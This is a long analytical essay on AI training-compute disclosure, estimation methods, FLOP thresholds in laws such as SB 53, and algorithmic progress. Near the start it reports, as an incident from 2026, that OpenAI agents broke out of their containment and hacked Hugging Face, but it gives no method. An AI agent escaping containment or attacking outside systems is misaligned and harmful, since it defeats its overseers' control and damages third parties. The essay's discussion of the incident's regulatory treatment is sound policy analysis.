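OpenAI published the training compute of GPT-3 in 2020. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. In a November 2026 post, Jakub Pachocki was unusually open about OpenAI's pretraining loss but gave no compute totals. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the unusually fast fall in loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. The investment in compute could mean larger training runs, more experiments or both.

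Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. A Blackwell chip can do roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, about seven times as many as an A100. If all 100,000 ran at 40% of that speed, they would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days and reach 7 × 10^26 in three months. The model could easily be above 10^26, but confirming this would require knowing how long the chips ran, how many worked at once, and how much of the time went to RL, which often uses chips less efficiently.

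In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. California said that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. McCandlish has said that reliance on this level kept the incident outside regulation, which seems at first to suggest that the OpenAI model was below it.

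That would be a big discovery, but the evidence is weak. A "reporting threshold" can also refer to the harm an incident causes. SB 53 addresses catastrophes such as death or serious injury to 50 or more people, or damage above $1 billion, and the state may have meant that the hack caused less harm than this. McCandlish also says Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures. It is safer to treat the OpenAI model's training compute as unknown.

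Google used to be fairly open about its training compute. Its 2022 paper on PaLM gave the number of parameters (540 billion) and training tokens (780 billion), so anyone could calculate the total compute. Its December 2023 report on the first Gemini models named the types of chip but gave neither the total compute nor the largest model's parameter count. After OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss figures in late 2026, people online called on Google to do the same.

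xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, prefers ratios. It announced in February 2025 that it had trained Grok 3 with ten times the compute of previous state-of-the-art models, without saying which models or how much they used. For Grok 4, that July, it said it had done RL "at pretraining scale". If so, a count of pretraining alone, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, would miss a large part of the total.

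Some people have suggested that xAI may already have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Colossus, the company's data centre in Memphis, was thought to be the only single site large enough for such a run. That is evidence that xAI could have done the run, but not a disclosure that it did.

All these companies have a commercial reason to withhold their compute totals, since rivals can use a total to judge how efficient a company's methods are. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figure hurt the company competitively, but thought the issue had become too important to keep the figure private.

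### What counts as one training run

Even a developer that wanted to publish everything would have to decide which compute to count. The formula of 6 × parameters × tokens covers only the work that ended up in the final model. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining, about one every three hours. After a crash, the developer restarts from the last saved copy and repeats the work done since then. Meta kept these losses small and spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. But a developer that abandons a run halfway to start again with a better design can lose half a run's worth of compute, none of which appears in the finished model's total.

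The disclosed figures also leave out experiments. Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta trained many small models to work out the best size for it, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each. The largest of these used less than a three-thousandth of the main run's compute, so a few dozen would hardly change the total. Experiments could add much more at a company that tests thousands of ideas, some of them at large scale. DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 explicitly excludes its earlier research and experiments.

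Anthropic is an extreme case because its models do so much of the development work. According to the company's IPO filing, as described in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude runs experiments and generates and processes training data. Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Little of the compute for this use would appear in the total for a single training run.

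Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. Generating a trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per active parameter per token. If the developer kept only the best of every ten attempts, a trillion usable tokens would take about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A smaller model trained on this text could have an official training total of 10^24 FLOP, even though generating the text took eight times as much.

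The boundary between one model and the next is also unclear. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic keep pretraining the same model and release improved versions along the way, and guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP on a first version, then 3 × 10^25 on further pretraining and another 3 × 10^25 on RL. Each step is below 10^26, but the total for the final model is 1.2 × 10^26. SB 53 would count all of it, because its total includes fine-tuning and later modifications, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. McCandlish's clarification about RL leaves unclear whether Anthropic counted its updated models this way.

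Teacher models make the biggest difference. Developers often train a large model and then train a smaller one to imitate its predictions, which is called distillation. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick this way, with a much larger model called Behemoth as the teacher. By the formula, Maverick took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and a training set of more than 30 trillion tokens, and one pass through 30 trillion tokens would take about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

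There are at least three defensible totals for Maverick's training compute. Its own training used well below 10^25. Counting the predictions of its teacher, Behemoth, would add 1.3 × 10^25 if Behemoth had to make one for each of Maverick's 22 trillion tokens, for a total of 1.5 × 10^25. (Meta avoided most of this extra compute by training the two models together, so that it could reuse predictions Behemoth was making anyway.) Dalrymple's rule, which counts everything in a model's causal history, would include all of Behemoth's training and give about 5.4 × 10^25. That is more than twice the Existential Risk Observatory's cap and 24 times the compute for Maverick's own training.

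Under the same rule, Claude models could exceed 10^26 FLOP. If four successive models each take 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and each writes some of the next one's training data, the fourth has a causal history of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, though no single run comes near that level. Anthropic's filing describes roughly this process, with each version of Claude helping to build the next. Every generation adds to the count, so a developer that works this way would eventually have models over any fixed limit under Dalrymple's rule, however efficient its training became.

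## What outside estimates show

When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI keeps the largest public database of such estimates, with more than 3,700 models. It has identified 33 models that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, at least ten times the 10^24 cap proposed in 2023. Some of these estimates are almost as reliable as a disclosure and others are educated guesses, depending mainly on the method.

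### Three ways to estimate training compute

The most reliable method is to calculate 6 × parameters × training tokens, which works when the developer has published both numbers. This gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Doubao-pro, a model from TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × top speed of each chip × seconds × utilisation

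Chips spend some of their time waiting for data or for each other, so they reach only a fraction of their top speed, called utilisation. GPT-4 is rumoured to have been trained on 20,000 to 25,000 A100s. If 22,500 of them ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the total would be about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25. Outsiders rarely know any of these inputs exactly, and the errors multiply. For GPT-4.5, Epoch puts the training run at 90 to 165 days, which alone changes the total by a factor of 1.8.

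Analysts can estimate training compute from cost instead of a chip count, because dividing the cost by a chip's hourly rental price gives the number of chip-hours. Epoch AI's central estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, based on Anthropic's remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

The third method estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the new model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. It left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, since they use extra compute when answering and so can score higher than expected for their training compute.

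To check this method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute one at a time and estimated each from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. Training the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it over a 10^25 threshold. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6.

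The errors can also all go in one direction. The method assumes that the model being estimated needed about as much compute to reach a given score as the models used to fit the curve. If a developer has better training methods, its models score higher for the same compute and the estimate comes out too high. This makes the best models from the most secretive companies the hardest to estimate from scores. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by using only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because training methods had improved too much by the time that model was released.

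### The 33 models at or above 10^25

Epoch graded nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. None of the nine high-precision estimates is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight of the speculative entries, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure, only a judgement that the model probably took more than 10^25.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Grade | Main basis |
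|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Chips and training time |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Training cost |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision | Parameters and tokens |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores and hardware |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
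| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | Chips, training time and xAI's statements |

Of the 25 models with a figure, 13 are above the Existential Risk Observatory's proposed cap of 2.2 × 10^25, and only Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 are above 10^26. The evidence for Grok 3 is good. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably used about as much compute as GPT-4, that Sonnet 4 may have been a scaled-up version, and that Opus 4 was larger still. This gave a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so Opus 4 could easily be below 10^26.

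GPT-4.5 may be over the 10^26 FLOP limit. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts its pretraining cost at $200 million, though a note there suggests the real figure was closer to the $500 million or so that xAI spent on Grok 4. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its top speed, $200 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the estimate from benchmark scores. An error of that size is ordinary for the benchmark method, but it could determine whether the model is counted as over the limit.

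Besides the 33, Epoch AI named 22 models that it believes took less than 10^25, though it can't rule out that they took more. The estimates are least certain for video models, which have no standard benchmarks. Epoch put OpenAI's Sora above 10^25 because it produced better video than a Meta model known to be just under that level. But in its work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch used a hundredfold range, from 10^24 to 10^26, for a later version called Sora Turbo.

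The list largely ends in mid-2025. It counts versions built on the same base model as a single entry and leaves out models that developers never announced. The true number of models above 10^25 is probably well over 33 by now, though the list doesn't show by how much.

### The trend since GPT-4

In a July 2026 summary, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for the largest models was growing fivefold each year, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it knew of was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI had released the model a year earlier.

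A simple test is to project forward from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, assuming training compute grows four- or fivefold each year.

| Date | At 4 times a year | At 5 times a year | Largest run with a published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Grok 3, 4.6 × 10^26 |
| July 2025 | 5.3 × 10^26 | 9.0 × 10^26 | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 |
| December 2026 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 8.8 × 10^27 | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 |

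Grok 3's estimated compute was on the faster trend, and Grok 4's was just below the slower one. Since then the trend has risen about tenfold and the largest estimate has not changed, so the trend is now 8 to 18 times higher. If no model has exceeded Grok 4, the compute used for the largest model has grown by an average of about 2.3 times a year since GPT-4.

Missing information may explain part of this gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says in a note that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025, which is just before the estimates stop rising. A developer may have done a much larger training run without disclosing it.

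Some evidence suggests that the slowdown is real, however. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Blackwell chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about 17 months to reach even the lower trend figure of 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or more than eight months in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. GPT-6 Astra is therefore probably below the trend, even if it is the largest model OpenAI has trained.

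By 2025, the most capable models were no longer the ones trained with the most compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI observed that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. Threefold growth over that period is 55% a year. In 2023, Nardo had proposed limiting growth to 58% a year. Most of the best models stayed within that rate without any law, if growth is measured from GPT-4 rather than from Nardo's much lower starting point.

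### Where the computing power went instead

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest case of a developer choosing a smaller run. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI thinks it used less compute than GPT-4.5, but gives no exact figure.

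The reason was that post-training had become a better use of compute. According to Epoch AI, the techniques behind reasoning models, which arrived around September 2024, let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the old kind. The tenfold saving is approximate and varies between benchmarks.

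OpenAI could in principle have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and training tasks than it had time for, and Anthropic was ahead in coding. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Smaller models are also cheaper to run for users.

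This saving can't last long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining, it catches up in eight months at that rate, after which further increases are expensive. Epoch therefore expected training runs to start growing quickly again, and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. The prediction about GPT-6 was very probably right, since the chips reported for GPT-6 Astra could exceed Epoch's compute figure for GPT-4.5 in a little over a week.

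Experiments use much of the compute that doesn't go to final training runs. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks that GPT-5 took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. Serving paying customers took 27% of that, and the other 73%, about $6.5 billion, went on training, research, free users and other uses. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Even if half of the $6.5 billion went on free users, the rest would pay for more than 20 such runs. Anthropic also uses other chips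 and may pay different prices, but its final training runs are clearly a small part of its compute spending.

### Data centres kept growing

The supply of chips doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew about fourfold a year, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. Epoch considers these company totals more tentative than its usual data. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could repeat all of Grok 4's training in about nine days, or complete a run of 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in a little over nine weeks. But OpenAI would have had to stop nearly everything else, including ChatGPT.

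The largest single sites have grown almost as fast. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, when xAI opened its first Colossus site. At that rate, about 3.3-fold a year, the record grew more than fivefold from July 2025 to December 2026, while the largest published estimate of the compute used in a training run didn't grow.

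*Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of Epoch's explanation of the method, gives the period for this trend as August 2024 to April 2028. Nearly half of that period was still in the future when Epoch published the estimate, so the trend depends partly on plans. The data covers only about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity, but Epoch looked for the biggest sites first and thinks it has probably missed few of them.

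Limits on the length of training runs may also make it harder for developers to return to growth of four or five times a year. Runs have been using more chips and lasting longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to the longer runs. Runs can't keep getting longer forever, because a competitor that starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. Without that third, measured on a logarithmic scale, growth of 4.6 times a year would fall to about 2.8 times. Epoch thinks growth could slow after 2027 unless developers compensate by using more chips.

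A company's total compute is becoming easier to estimate than the compute used for an individual training run. Developers have to tell investors what they spend on compute, but they aren't under similar pressure to publish the FLOP used for one model. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presented estimates of the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and serving users. These estimates are useful for following the industry, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether a particular model is above a limit.

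### How many models were supposed to pass each level

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses estimates of past models to project how many will cross a threshold in future. Its median projection is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about ten in a conservative scenario and about 80 in an aggressive one. For 2030, the median is 235, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one.

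Epoch first projects the compute used in each year's largest training run, based on how much developers invest in chips, how much computation a dollar buys and how long the run lasts. In the median scenario, that compute grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. Epoch then estimates the compute used for the year's other models from the historical pattern, in which a few models are close to the largest and many more are far below it, and counts how many models exceed each threshold.

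If the largest run is smaller than expected, the whole distribution moves down with it. The median scenario has 11 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run by 2030, and this number grows 11% a year, which implies about seven in 2026. If the largest run of 2026 was about 10^27 FLOP, only those seven or so, plus a few from 2025, would be above 10^26. The total would be close to the conservative scenario's ten, even though that scenario assumed disappointing progress in AI and actual progress has been strong.

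Kumar and Manning projected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. They also used Epoch's data on notable models and a similar method, modeling how each year's releases are distributed over training compute and counting those above the threshold. This range is easier to believe. Developers produced the 33 models on Epoch's list in a little over two years, or about 14 a year. Reaching 103 would take 20 a year from mid-2025, a modest increase, while reaching 306 would take 78 a year. A pause in the growth of the largest runs would also affect this count less, because those runs are already far above 10^25.

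### Which estimates Anthropic's disclosure puts in doubt

Anthropic has stated that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which makes the median projection of 30 models above that level look too high. Epoch's method would have predicted several models that large from a company with so much computing power. The statement barely weakens Kumar and Manning's range, because a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP still counts towards it.

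The 1.5 × 10^26 figure for Claude Opus 4 now looks doubtful, but it isn't refuted. Anthropic released that model in 2025, and its later models could have needed less compute because of better methods. Still, the lower half of Epoch's range seems more likely than it did before. The estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are unaffected, because Anthropic's training efficiency isn't evidence of how long xAI ran its chips.

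The disclosure is a bigger problem for any method that infers compute from a model's quality or price. One example is Vladimir Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 models, discussed under backslashN's post. A model with more active parameters costs more to run, so Nesov estimated the model's size from its price, using assumptions about profit margins and chip efficiency. Nesov then assumed that Anthropic had trained it on the number of tokens that makes the best use of the compute.

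The original estimate was based on 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per active parameter. The usual formula then gives 6 × 6.5 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov suggested 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25. Together, these two modest changes cut the estimate to a quarter, from well above 10^26 to below it. The number of parameters matters most because it affects the total twice, directly and through the number of tokens.

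Nesov made a similar cut to a forecast for 2027. The earlier guess for a frontier model's first pretraining run that year was 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, in line with growth of four to five times a year since GPT-4. Nesov now expects about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic for the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January. That would still be about three times Epoch's figure for Grok 4 and 15 times the level most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under.

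## How much more a given amount of compute now buys

Developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, so the 10^24 FLOP that Miotti and Wasil proposed as a global cap in October 2023 can train a much better model today than it could then. Matching that model in late 2023 would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP by an older estimate of about threefold improvement a year, or 2.5 × 10^26 by a newer estimate of sixfold. Both amounts are above the highest numerical cap anyone proposed that year.

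Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean any improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same ability with less compute. They measure it either by comparing models from different years or by training models with old and new methods side by side, and the two approaches give quite different estimates.

### Comparing models from different years

If a 2023 model has the same loss as a 2021 model but took a quarter of the compute to train, methods have improved fourfold in two years, or twofold a year. Real models rarely match this neatly, so researchers fit a formula to many of them at once. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that it took half as much pretraining compute to reach the same performance after every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in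 the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, within a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives much the same range, two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study.

Developers keep most loss figures for recent models secret, and benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead puts 179 models on a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. It gives each model an ability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, chosen to best reproduce the actual scores. The scale can rank two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores connect the tests. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with different units.

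To separate better methods from more compute, they assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute raises a model's ability, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's models (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's ability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

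This estimate is very uncertain, mainly because of k. Each family has only four models, and the yearly gain is fourfold using Llama 2 but twentyfold using Llama 3.1. If k is low, compute does little to raise ability, so better methods have to explain more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range runs from no progress to 50-fold a year.

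| Version of the estimate | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 6-fold |
| Including models that learned from a larger one | 5-fold |
| Following the models with the best methods, not the most able | 9-fold |
| Estimating k from all models, following the most able | 2.7-fold |
| Estimating k from all models, following the best methods | 3.5-fold |
| Comparing models of similar ability directly | 10-fold (median) |

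The two lowest figures are probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a fit to all models attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from methods. The direct comparison is the least reliable, with results from 2-fold to 400-fold. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and had similar ability with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that gain were repeated every month, the improvement would be 244 million-fold a year.

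*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. The highest estimates measure how quickly developers match an ability that someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. Prices suggest a figure nearer the low end. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a study of the cost of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the price fell 3.2-fold a year. This is the cost of using a model, not training it, though many of the same improvements reduce both.

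Sixfold seems a reasonable central estimate and threefold a cautious one.

### What 10^24 FLOP is worth now

About 3.1 years passed between *Taking control* (end of October 2023) and early December 2026, so the total gain is the yearly rate raised to the power of 3.1.

| Yearly gain | Total gain | 10^24 FLOP now does the work of | Cap that would hold ability at its 2023 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 6 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
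| 3-fold | 30 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^22 |
| 6-fold | 250 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^21 |
| 9-fold | 900 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^21 |

Several of the people who proposed caps wanted them to fall as methods improved, and the last column shows roughly how far. If methods improve threefold a year, the cap would now be about a tenth of the compute used for the original GPT-3. If they improve ninefold a year, it would be almost down to 10^21, the level at which Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty began to regulate training.

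Developers who obeyed the proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP could by now have roughly matched GPT-4, which used about 21 times that much compute, but they would still be well behind GPT-5. With k at 0.168, a model trained at the cap by GPT-4's methods would have scored 1.1, about 0.5 lower than GPT-4. Adding 3.1 years of better methods, at 0.3 a year, brings the score to 2.0, about the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. On the fit that gives a 2.7-fold gain a year, the smaller run lowers the score by 0.67 and better methods add 0.65, so the model ends up almost level with GPT-4.

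Ho and colleagues also checked this directly by following models trained with nearly the same compute over time. In the two narrow compute bands closest to 10^24 FLOP, the best score rose by 0.3 a year, the rate the formula predicts. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the bands contain only seven and four models, and the rise in other bands ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 a year.

Falling requirements also make a limit harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* points out that once a dangerous model takes little enough compute, people can train it on small clusters of chips that nobody monitors. If requirements fall sixfold a year, a job that took 10^24 FLOP in October 2023 would take 10^21 by September 2027, which a single A100 running at top speed could do in five weeks. If they fall threefold a year, the job would reach that level in early 2030. But both dates assume that better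 methods help small training runs as much as large ones, and there is good evidence that they don't.

### Training old and new methods side by side

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out why AI methods had become an estimated 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than half. The savings also overlapped, so a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times more efficient than the older design, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual savings together.

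They then compared whole designs at different sizes. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and it replaced an older type called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, which took larger runs.

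Around 2022, developers corrected the split between parameters and training text, which also saves more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

A figure like "threefold a year" can therefore include gains that come from building bigger models rather than from inventing new methods. For example, a new method might save a factor of 10 at 10^22 FLOP and 100 at 10^24. Even if nobody invented anything else, each year's largest model would look more efficient than the last, compared with the old method, as long as developers kept building bigger models. An analyst would report steady progress even though only the amount of compute was changing. A cap would stop the largest runs from growing, which would end this part of the progress, so the figures of 30 and 250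 may be too high.

However, the finding is less of a problem for a cap of 10^24 FLOP than it first seems. Both big changes happened before October 2023, so they don't show how quickly methods have improved since. A run of 10^24 FLOP is also already large, about three times the size of GPT-3's, so developers could get most of the transformer's benefit below the cap. The finding matters more for a cap of 10^21 FLOP. It also depends on a lot of extrapolation, because the largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained in these comparisons had 29 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

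*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better methods help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, if compute stops growing, AI ability levels off no matter how many new methods people invent. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that this would happen. Developers may have found methods that suit huge training runs because those were the runs they were doing. If a limit held compute fixed, they would probably look for ways to get more out of small runs, as university labs already do.

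In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed target as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The record has fallen from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two, a 33-fold improvement in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The 78th record dates from March 2026, so training has become roughly six times faster each year, at a scale far below any proposed limit. Not all of this is algorithmic progress in the sense used here. The contest measures time, and some of the improvements make the chips do more operations per second without reducing the number of operations, which wouldn't help anyone stay under a FLOP limit. A technique that works for one small model also may not work for others.

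The findings of *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) are harder to reconcile with a sixfold yearly gain. The paper separates improvements that all developers share from those specific to one company. The shared improvements totaled only 7.5-fold, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. The paper concludes that compute was the main reason the best models got better, and that better methods made the most difference to models below the frontier.

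Kaplan argues that better methods have mattered more than compute in recent years. The disagreement may be partly about whose methods they mean. The study found that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same ability, so one company could be improving much faster than the shared average. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he doesn't have their figures. The study also appeared in February 2026, before most of this year's models. If differences near 61-fold are common, the same limit of 10^24 would be strict for one company and fairly generous for another.

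### Progress that needs a larger model

Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have learned from a larger model, as Llama 4 Maverick did. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it private. Anthropic reportedly used it to write training data for Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers. This makes commercial sense because a smaller model is much cheaper to run. Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens of output for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

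If a comparison counts only the compute used to train the small model, all of this looks like algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to have learned from other models from their main estimate, but developers often don't disclose this, and even OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Adding the known cases back barely changed the estimate, which suggests either that such cases have little effect or that many undisclosed ones were already in the data.

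If everyone had obeyed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, nobody could have trained a new teacher model above it. Developers could still have used existing models, such as GPT-4, to train smaller ones, but those existing models would not have improved.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a rough idea of how much followers gain from leaders. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them, so following is worth about seven months. Following includes training on the leaders' outputs and copying ideas that the leaders have already shown to work. At the pace Ho and colleagues measured for the best models, 0.55 a year, seven months is about 0.32 on their ability scale, as much as a full year of better methods adds at fixed compute. Developers under a universal cap would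 have to do without much of this help, so their progress would probably be slower than the historical rate.

### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of its codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, then changed very little for almost three years. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4 and that the loss began falling quickly with GPT-5.3. It was 0.761 by GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased model from November has reached 0.732, according to 机器之心.

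If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 means that GPT-4 gave the correct next token a probability of about 40% on average (using the geometric mean). For GPT-6.2 Astra the figure is 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR, the testing organisation formerly called ARC Evals, measured the acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

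The curve doesn't show how much of the fall came from better methods, because OpenAI hasn't said how much compute each model used. As a rough check, Kaplan's 2020 scaling law has an exponent of about 0.05, which means that lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.761 would take about 36 times GPT-4's compute, or 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The 100,000 chips that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-6 Astra could do almost that much in three months. The real requirement could be much higher, because the exponent comes from different text and a formula with no minimum loss. Still, more compute alone might explain a large part of OpenAI's progress.

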